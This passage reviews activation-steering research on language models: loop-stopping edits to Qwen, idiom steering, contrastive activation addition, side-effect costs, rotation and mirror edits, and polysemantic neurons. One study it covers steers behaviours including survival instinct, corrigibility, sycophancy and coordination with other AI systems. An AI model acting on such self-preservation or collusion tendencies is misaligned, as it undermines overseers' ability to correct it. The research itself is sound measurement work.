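The edit is stored in the weights, but adding −6s times r to the residual stream at test time would have the same effect, which is why Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call it activation steering in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. An ordinary steering vector has a fixed strength, but here the strength is a linear function of the current activations. The edit multiplies the activations' component along r by −5, which would be called a scaling intervention if it were applied to a neuron.

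The edit also acts on productive reasoning, at roughly two-thirds of its strength during loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) measured an average s of 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on finished answers in layer 15, and 0.129 and 0.091 in layer 19.

Astra found the settings by trial and error on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
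| All neurons, component along r removed | 33% |
| All neurons, component multiplied by −1 | 43% |
| All neurons, component multiplied by −2 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, component multiplied by −5 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

Reversing the component worked better than deleting it, and the random direction did little, so the gain depended on finding a suitable direction.

#### The scores, and what they measure

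| Test | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

Takehi and colleagues write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". They explain that fixing loops in this way isn't the same as improving the model's mathematics.

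The results with thinking mode switched off, which is the model's default, support this. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an independent re-run of the unedited model in this mode scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how answers were counted. Another replication, by Jonathan Coletti, tested both versions in both modes:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
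|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited | 50.2 | 43.6 |

With thinking off, there were few loops to stop, and the edit lowered the score by 2.2 points.

Syed tested a different edit that also stops the loops, and found more direct evidence that the unedited model could detect a finished answer. At the position where the edited model ended its reasoning, the unedited model gave the end marker a probability above 0.5 in 94% of cases. But the unedited model rarely reached such a position on its own.

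#### Does the strength need to depend on the input?

Adding a constant vector can also stop the loops. Syed used gradient descent to train a small number of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. Many of these weights carried the output of channels whose activations barely varied. Changing such a channel's output weights adds nearly the same vector at every token, so Syed tried adding a fixed vector in each of the first three layers of the unedited model. On 96 problems, accuracy was 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the corresponding weight edit and 11.5% with neither.

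Syed's constant push, an edit of 1,398 weights, scored higher than Astra's edit under a short token limit and lower under a long one. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, the scores were 45.7% and 52.1%. Syed's edit makes the model finish early, sometimes too early, while Astra's leaves it reasoning for much longer.

The two worked best together. Syed added a larger trained edit to Astra's, and the combination scored 62.2% at half strength. Stopping loops helps only if the model still reasons long enough to solve the problem. At full strength, the median answer shrank to 1,068 tokens and the score was only 49.7%.

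Input-dependent steering can also be more selective than Astra's version. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's answers as looping or productive, then used linear programming to choose strengths meant to push every looping token away from r by at least δ while moving every productive token by no more than ε. With Astra's direction, editing only eight neurons per layer scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Wang, Hsu and colleagues instead trained a vector to determine the strength from the current activation, and report that this improved the edit further.

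Astra's more useful contribution may have been finding the direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did. The gap was smaller in Barry's tests, where steering with Astra's direction scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and 69.6% on GSM8K, compared with 47.8% and 65.4% for a direction from real answers.

### Memorisation and reasoning in idioms

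Understanding an idiom can require remembering its meaning and working out from context whether the speaker intends it literally. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tried to strengthen each ability with a steering vector. They tested this on multiple-choice questions about 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects.

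Their vector r was the average residual stream on prompts that call for reasoning minus the average on prompts that call for recall. They added 0.1 times r to favour reasoning and subtracted it to favour memorisation. They computed some vectors from the idiom questions and others from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The table groups languages by how much digital text and support they have, and shows the average gain for each group in percentage points.

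| Model and source of vector | Steered towards | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, idioms | Memorisation | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| | Reasoning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | Memorisation | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| | Reasoning | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 4B, idioms | Memorisation | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| | Reasoning | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
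| Qwen 3 4B, MMLU-Pro | Memorisation | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Low-resource languages gained most in every row. Almheiri and colleagues suggest this is because these languages had more room to improve. They also conclude that memorisation and reasoning are intertwined, because a remembered meaning gives the model something to reason about.

But these gains could easily come from how the researchers chose the layer. For Llama, they tried 15 layers and reported the best one separately for each combination of language, task, vector and steering direction. The data include about 100 idioms for most low-resource languages, so a typical test has 100 to 200 questions. A gain of 0.6 points is then about one extra correct answer. If each layer independently had a one-in-four chance of gaining at least one answer by luck, the best of 15 would show a gain 99% of the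 time.

This would also explain why opposite edits both helped. Small tests could exaggerate the gains in low-resource languages too, since one lucky answer raises the score more on a small test. But test size can't be the whole explanation, because the medium-resource languages had tests about as small and gained less.

### Can steering supply an ability the model lacks?

The large gains are consistent with steering either triggering an ability the model already has or suppressing a fault that interferes with it. Testing this explanation requires evidence of the ability that doesn't depend on steering, because otherwise any success could count as proof that the model already had it. That evidence came from prompts with worked examples in Todd and colleagues' work, and from the model's scores with thinking off in the Qwen experiments. The evidence for truthfulness is weaker because it comes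 from a trained probe rather than the model's own answers.

Astra's failure to improve Gemma 3 270M's mathematics much also fits, because that model rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) treats this as a fair negative control, but notes that Astra was run only once for each computing budget, so another attempt might have done better.

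A possible counterexample comes from combining function vectors. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in a list" from three others:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The table compares such vectors with ten worked examples and with a vector averaged from examples of the full task. All scores are for GPT-J and include questions it couldn't answer even when given examples.

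| Task on the last item in a list | Ten examples | Task's own vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalised first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Company that makes a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |

On capital cities, the combined vector scored nearly twice as high as ten examples did, so steering can outperform examples. But GPT-J already knew many capitals and could copy the last item of a list. The vector seems to have combined these two skills better than the examples did, and this approach failed on translation and antonyms.

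Syed's combined edit is harder to explain. It scored 62.2%, at least ten points above the unedited Qwen with thinking off, so it did more than recover the model's performance in its default mode. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning itself, while the constant push helps the model stop when it is done. Alternatively, the model may already have learned in training to solve these extra problems through long reasoning, but loops prevented it from doing so. The second explanation would be more likely if the unedited model occasionally solved them over many attempts.

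Steering vectors trained on a lot of data may come closest to teaching a model something new. The post *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. This normally requires fine-tuning with about 175 million trainable parameters. The experimenter instead trained two constant vectors per layer, about 295,000 numbers in total, on roughly a million examples. Accuracy was close to the fine-tuned model's on a test of finding a hidden word but clearly lower on a test about invented people. Even if this is a new ability, a vector that needs a million training examples is of little use for a language with no labelled examples of the task.

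## What does steering for behaviour cost in other abilities?

Steering can also change how a model behaves, for example by making it more honest or less inclined to flatter the user. This usually weakens other abilities, and a stronger edit tends to weaken them more. By limiting the strength, researchers have mostly kept losses on multiple-choice tests within 3 points. But the same edits lowered scores by an average of 10 points on a school mathematics test, which the researchers had not used to choose the edits. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt tends to do less damage.

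### Contrastive activation addition

A common way to steer behaviour is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues described in 2024. It starts with questions that have two opposite answers. For sycophancy, one answer agrees with an opinion the user has stated and the other disagrees. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and records the residual stream at the answer. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the states for the two answers to question i, the steering vector at that layer is

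v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

This is the same formula as for a language vector, but with two opposite answers instead of two languages. As before, the edit adds αv to the stream, and a negative α weakens the behaviour.

Both sides of the subtraction contain the same questions, so the topics largely cancel out and v mostly reflects what distinguishes the answers.

### Steering under a limit on losses

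In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how far CAA could change a behaviour without lowering accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 points on any of three multiple-choice tests. The tests were MMLU (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

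Raj studied seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj scored each behaviour by the average probability of the answer that showed it, counting only the two answers on offer.

For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer using behaviour scores alone, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer. A strength qualified if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit on accuracy loss in all three tests. Suppose the limit is 3 points and an edit lowers MMLU accuracy by 1 point. It passes on MMLU if the interval runs from −2.2 to 0.2, but not if it runs from −3.5 to 1.5. Raj used the qualifying strength that changed the behaviour most, or left the model unedited if no qualifying strength was useful.

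Raj then froze these settings and tested them on new questions. An edit held up if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and still met the limit on all three tests. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases at each limit:

| Limit on losses | Cases with an edit | Edits that held up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
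| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all the distinct edits chosen at any limit, behaviour shifted by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Accuracy held up less well on new questions: of the 24 edits chosen at the 1-point limit, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 met the limit on accuracy.

Some of those failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit changes 4% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse, so its true effect on accuracy is zero. On 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change is √60 / 1500, or about 0.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 1 point either way. This edit would fail a 1-point limit about half the time on each test, but would almost never fail a 3-point limit. The rise from 37.5% to 72.7% may therefore be due as much to the size of the tests as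 to damage from the edits.

#### Random and shuffled controls

Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so Raj compared the 109 distinct edits with three kinds of random edit, using 20 of each kind per edit. The first kind was a random direction with the same length as the CAA vector. The second was computed from the same examples as the CAA vector, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random before averaging. The third was a random direction scaled until it disturbed next-token predictions on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as CAA did.

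| Edit | Average shift in behaviour (points) | Cases where CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of random edits |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 12.4 | |
| Random, same length | 0.1 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled answers | 0.1 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disturbance | 0.3 | 92 of 109 |

The direction clearly matters. CAA beat the shuffled vectors least often, probably because those vectors aren't entirely random. If chance leaves slightly more pairs in their original order than swapped, the average keeps a little of the true direction, and rescaling the average to full length magnifies that part. Some shuffled vectors may therefore steer quite well while others steer the opposite way, so their average effect is still close to zero.

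#### Damage on unprotected tests

Raj also ran the edits chosen at the 3-point limit on two tests that were not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%, and it rose more for edits that were large relative to the residual stream (a rank correlation of 0.82).

The GSM8K result comes from only 64 questions, so each answer is worth 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear loss individually. The average over all 56 is more reliable than any single case, but every case used the same questions, so a larger test could give a noticeably different figure. Even so, a limit on three multiple-choice tests evidently didn't protect the model's ability to write out a solution.

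### Steering compared with asking

If a user can just ask for a behaviour, steering has to offer something that the request doesn't. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with prompting using SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics. It tests 19 methods that edit activations, two that use prompts and two that fine-tune the model, all on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

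The task was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. The concepts, 500 for most methods, came from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For the main prompting method, another model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed that instruction before the request.

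#### How SteerScope measures side effects

Eleven of the 15 metrics measure side effects. They cover relevance to the request, fluency, knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, mathematics, instruction-following, two kinds of social bias, success of attempts to elicit harmful answers, and refusal of harmless requests. For a metric where higher is better, the degradation is

d = (score before − score after) / range of the scale

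For a metric where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way. The composite side effect is the average of the 11 degradations:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Suppose an edit lowers relevance from 1.8 to 1.2 on its 2-point scale and MMLU accuracy from 58% to 55%, and changes nothing else. The degradations are 0.30 and 0.03, so D is 0.33 / 11, or 0.03. The composite is small even though the answers have become much less relevant, so the separate scores are worth checking too.

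#### The result

In both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method also had a larger composite side effect. The best-known of these was A-PSR, which adds a trained vector at every layer and adjusts that vector's strength to the current activation. In the 9B model, it raised the expression score by 1.30 out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

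The conclusion doesn't depend much on weighting the 11 metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both measures. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, this figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. The claim is still modest, because a user who needs very strong expression might accept a greater loss in other abilities to get it.

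Steering also has the practical advantage that a user can raise α gradually, whereas a prompt has no such setting, as Yang and colleagues point out. Changing a prompt from "mention this" to "mention this briefly" may weaken the effect, but by an unpredictable amount.

Prompting may do well on side effects partly because a model can ignore an irrelevant instruction. A request to mention a concept is unlikely to change the model's answer on a multiple-choice exam, whereas a steering vector alters the computation whatever the question is. Five of the 11 side-effect metrics compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they should favour prompting. These metrics are still fair, since users also want a steered model to answer unrelated questions correctly.

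#### The same comparison in other languages

Yang and colleagues built the edits for English and also tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The results here are for the 2B model, and all use 2-point scales. The simple steering vector is the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept, much as in CAA. LoRA is the fine-tuning method that Mondal and colleagues used.

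| Method | Gain in expression: English, others | Loss of relevance: English, others | Loss of fluency: English, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| Simple steering vector | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The simple vector expressed the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but did more than twice as much damage. Someone who checked only for the concept would conclude that the vector transferred perfectly. Its strength was chosen on English requests, so a weaker setting might have suited the other languages better.

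The comparison may understate what the simpler methods can do. Yang and colleagues edited layer 20 in both models for every single-layer method. That layer is about halfway through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model, later than any layer Raj selected. The main conclusion held in both models, so a poor choice of layer can't easily explain all of it.

#### Steering with features

Feature steering adds the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature instead of an average difference. In SteerScope, the two feature-steering methods and eight other activation methods each gained less than 0.1 on a 2-point score that combines expression, relevance and fluency in the 2B model. The feature-steering methods should have had an advantage, since the concepts came from descriptions of such features.

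Raj cites earlier work documenting losses in task accuracy and output quality, including *Mind the Performance Gap*, a February 2026 study of feature steering by Sprejer and colleagues. A feature that detects a concept may not be a good direction for steering a model to produce it, as with the language classifiers in *CLaS-Bench*.

### Can a different kind of edit avoid the cost?

Adding αv changes the activation's length as well as its direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) instead rotates the activation within a fixed plane, which keeps its length the same. If the part of an activation that lies in the plane has coordinates (3, 4), rotating it to point along the first axis gives (5, 0). The part outside the plane doesn't change. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point towards the behaviour's direction.

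Vu and Nguyen tried target angles at 10-degree intervals around the full circle, in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the adaptive version, scores on six benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of the unedited model and sometimes exceeded them. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost accuracy on all six benchmarks at angles between about 160 and 280 degrees. The non-adaptive version made the 3B models write incoherent text over a wide range of angles.

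These results are encouraging but imprecise. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points if the questions were a random sample. A 3-point loss at any one angle could easily go unnoticed, though it would be easier to detect if it appeared at many neighbouring angles.

#### Editing only some tokens

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to reduce the loss of other abilities by not changing activations that were already suitable. They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

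Let p be the position of a token's activation along the steering direction, and let m be the boundary that a classifier drew between, say, honest and dishonest answers. They compared three edits:

- The fixed edit adds the same amount to p at every token.
- The target edit moves p to a fixed value s if p is below m, and otherwise does nothing.
- The mirror edit changes p to p + 2α(m − p) if p is below m, and otherwise does nothing. With α = 1, this reflects p across the boundary.

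The table shows trait scores out of 100 under the hostile prompts, and accuracy on MMLU, at the settings they chose for each method.

| Edit | Honesty | MMLU with honesty edit | Compassion | MMLU with compassion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82 | 25 | 82 |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 66 | 75 | 78 |
| Mirror | 62 | 79 | 71 | 82 |

When used for honesty, the target edit lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, while the mirror edit lowered it by about 3. Herbster and colleagues explain that this model's activations on neutral text often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target edit changed activations on ordinary exam questions as if they were dishonest.

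This hurt the target edit more than the mirror edit because the target edit moves tokens just below the boundary much further. Suppose m is 0 and s is 10. The target edit moves a token at −0.1 to 10, while the mirror edit at α = 4, the strength used for honesty, moves it only to 0.7. The difference is smaller for a token at −1, which moves to 10 under the target edit and to 7 under the mirror edit.

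However, the mirror edit also restored the least honesty, 62 compared with 77, so its smaller loss on MMLU may come partly from weaker steering. Testing this would require comparing MMLU scores at strengths that produce equal honesty. The compassion results are more favourable to the mirror edit, which reached 71 with no measurable loss on MMLU.

### Multiple-choice scores and free-form writing

Steering can damage a model's written answers without lowering its multiple-choice scores, as with Belebele and MGSM. Raj also gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol graded each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and was not told which edit had produced the answer.

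| Behaviour | Steered against it | No edit | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination seems to have made the models hallucinate slightly more. But when the models were given two answers to choose between on TruthfulQA, seven of the same eight hallucination edits shifted their preference in the intended direction. An edit can apparently increase a model's preference for a true answer it is given without making it write fewer false ones.

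Some edits also stopped Llama 3.1 from finishing some of its answers. It had not finished 7 of 24 answers by 4,096 tokens when refusal was weakened, and 5 of 24 when hallucination was strengthened. A two-way choice test can't reveal this problem. Raj removed those prompts before grading, so the grades leave out the most obvious failures.

Steering can cause further damage over long conversations. When Herbster and colleagues steered for compassion with the fixed edit, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Repetition stayed stable with the mirror edit. A single-turn test would have missed most of this difference.

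But multiple-choice tests aren't always less sensitive, since in the same experiments scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell more than scores on either of two benchmarks based on written answers. Text can also stay fluent when the model has become worse at recalling facts. With the target edit for honesty, MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points, but a language model still rated the writing 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered model under an honest prompt.

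Written tests can exaggerate the damage from steering too. Vu and Nguyen found that the steered Qwen 2.5 3B often solved a mathematics problem but didn't put the answer in the expected format. Strict scoring marked these answers wrong, while a more lenient rule that took the last number in the text gave much higher scores.

### Forecasting effects on other behaviours

Steering for one behaviour also changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each behaviour they could steer, they varied the steering strength within the range where the model still wrote normal text. Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

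Steering one behaviour typically had significant side effects on 22 to 33 others, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Steering in random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions used.

A single axis, running roughly from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects of steering. For example, steering towards initiative also tended to produce longer explanations and more guidance. Length accounted for at most 19% of the measured side effects, so it didn't explain this pattern by itself.

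#### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several measures. So even if the vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty point in similar directions, adding one may not increase the other behaviour.

One reason cosine similarity can mispredict side effects is that it is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity gives the same prediction for both edits, so one prediction must be wrong. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

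Raj also found, across seven behaviours, that the cosine between two CAA vectors correlated only weakly with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other (rank correlation 0.29). When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04. Ong and colleagues found that a low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that an edit would leave refusal unchanged.

#### A forecast that allows for asymmetry

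Ong and colleagues replaced the comparison of two vectors with a calculation that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. They recorded activations while the unedited model wrote between 1,288 and 2,039 answers. From these they learned a matrix W that predicts the state at a later layer from the state at the edited layer. They also trained a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts its grade from the later state. If v is the steering vector for behaviour A, the forecast effect on behaviour B is

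(W v_A) · r_B

Here W v_A estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much that changes the grade for B. Swapping A and B gives (W v_B) · r_A, which can have the opposite sign.

In the tenth of cases where the method predicted the largest effects, it forecast the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simpler rule, based on how strongly the affected behaviour had responded to other edits, predicted the size of an effect better. Unlike the method, this rule needs earlier steering experiments.

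So the method can suggest which behaviours to test first, but it's too inaccurate to replace the tests. The grades are also uncertain. A second language model's grades closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced that ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

### What predicts whether a behaviour can be steered?

Some behaviours barely respond to steering, so trying to steer them is not worth any side effect. Of the 67 behaviours, Ong and colleagues could reliably steer 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The others may need a different layer, since the researchers used one layer per model.

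A useful sign is how well the model's activations separate examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. One measure is Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages along the steering direction divided by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 6 and 2, a spread of 2 gives a d of 2, while a spread of 8 gives a d of 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily.

In Llama 3.3 70B, Herbster and colleagues found almost no overlap for compassion and partial overlap for honesty. The mirror edit reversed 82% of the drop that the hostile prompt caused in the compassion score, compared with 55% of the drop in the honesty score. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 92% and 37%. Two traits are too few to establish a general rule, but overlap should matter for any edit that uses a boundary to decide which tokens to change.

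The best layer also varies by model. Raj selected layers 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen 2.5. A layer setting copied from one model to another could therefore fall outside the range where steering works.

Good results on one kind of question don't guarantee good results on another. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and statistically clear in nine. In the nine cases where the edit had a clear effect on the original kind of question, the median edit kept 46.5% of its effect on the other kind.

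### How to check a steering result

When an edit appears to improve a model's answers in Hindi, for example, the first step in checking it is to fix the layer, direction and strength before running the final test. If that test shows an unacceptable loss, the result is a failure. Choosing a new strength and rerunning the test would make the test part of tuning.

The test must also have enough questions to rule out a loss of the size claimed. If an edit changes 4% of answers but has no true effect on accuracy, a test needs about 4,200 questions for a 90% chance of showing, with a 95% confidence interval, that any loss is under 1 percentage point. It needs about 470 to show that any loss is under 3 percentage points.

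Comparing the real edit with random edits at the same layer shows how much of the gain comes from the chosen direction. The random edits should match the real one in length and, ideally, in how much they disturb predictions on unrelated text. For a Hindi vector, a shuffled control could swap the Hindi and English labels in randomly chosen pairs before averaging. Reversing the edit's sign is another easy control. Yang and colleagues found that some weak edits raised MMLU accuracy, but the gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the direction.

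Evaluations should also compare the edit with a well-written prompt. Both should produce about the same amount of the desired behaviour, because stronger steering usually has larger side effects. Plotting that behaviour against losses in other abilities at several strengths makes this possible, whereas testing each method at a single setting can be misleading.

Finally, some tests should not be used to choose the edit. For a Hindi edit, these could include written mathematics solutions in Hindi, perplexity on ordinary Hindi text, and a few tasks in English. At least one should require long answers, and answers that never finish should count as failures.

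## Why do these edits disrupt the task?

Mondal and colleagues attribute the damage to polysemantic neurons. In their account, a neuron that marks text as Hindi also takes part in other computations the task needs, so overwriting it to strengthen Hindi disrupts those too. They didn't test this, and three other explanations also fit the finding that overwriting often hurts performance.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
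|---|---|
| Shared neurons: the edited neurons do unrelated work for the task | Overwriting a neuron that has only one job is safe |
| Lost variation: a neuron's changes from token to token carry information, even if it has one job | Every constant does some harm, and adding to the activation does less |
| Necessary work: the model needs these neurons to read or write the language | Weakening the neurons does harm, mostly in their own language |
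| Off-distribution states: later layers receive combinations of values that they never met in training | Harm grows with the size of the edit, and random neurons pushed equally far do harm too |

More than one of these could be true, and different losses may have different causes.

### Missing information or wrong values?

Under the first two explanations, the edit does harm by deleting information. Every constant deletes the same information, so the harm done by the least harmful constant is a rough upper limit on the harm caused by losing that information.

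In Mondal and colleagues' results, this limit is usually low. They tried eight constants on 12 combinations of model, language and set of neurons. With the best constant, XNLI accuracy was never more than 1.6 points below the unedited model's, and XQuAD exact match was at most 1 point below in ten of the 12 combinations.

The limit is rough, because the best of eight scores is partly luck and an inserted value might happen to make up for some of the lost information. But missing information can't be the main cause of the worst XNLI result. Setting Mistral's Vietnamese threshold neurons to a low percentile reduced accuracy almost to guessing, while setting the same neurons to a high percentile did no harm, so the damage must come from the inserted values.

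The two exceptions on XQuAD both involve LAPE's Chinese neurons. Setting these neurons to even the best constant lowered exact match by 23 points in Llama and 12 in Mistral. The variation that a constant removes may well matter here. Many of the damaged answers were near misses, so these neurons possibly help the model start and end an answer in the right place.

### Superposition

A feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but the model may need to represent far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. For example, the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. These small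 overlaps cause little confusion if only a few concepts are present at once.

Each neuron is one axis of its layer's activation space, and the directions of many concepts have some component along that axis. The neuron is therefore active for all of these concepts, which makes it polysemantic. For example, Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

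Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model with two neurons represents two concepts along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). There is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are enough neurons for both concepts. But each neuron still responds to both, so overwriting either neuron would damage both concepts, as it would under superposition.

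Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress concepts in this way in the residual stream but not in their neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 entries.

If Linsefors is right, editing a neuron with a single function could still disturb other concepts once its output reaches the residual stream. Suppose an edit changes the output of 442 neurons, the number LAPE found for Vietnamese in this model, by one unit each in random directions. The total change along any other direction is typically √(442/4096), or about a third of a unit.

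Shifting random neurons should cause this kind of interference as much as shifting language neurons does. But in the distribution-aware experiments, shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations barely raised perplexity, so interference is probably a minor cause of the damage.

### Do most neurons have one job?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the cat-and-car example suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

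Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as growth from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata also trained versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, because the smaller versions would then have had more mixed neurons.

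In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

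Other work supports using neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

#### What this says about language neurons

These results weaken the shared-neuron explanation but don't rule it out. LAPE selected about 1% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Even if 90% of all neurons have one main function, every neuron in that 1% could belong to the other 10%. Checking this would require applying the same measures to the language neurons themselves.

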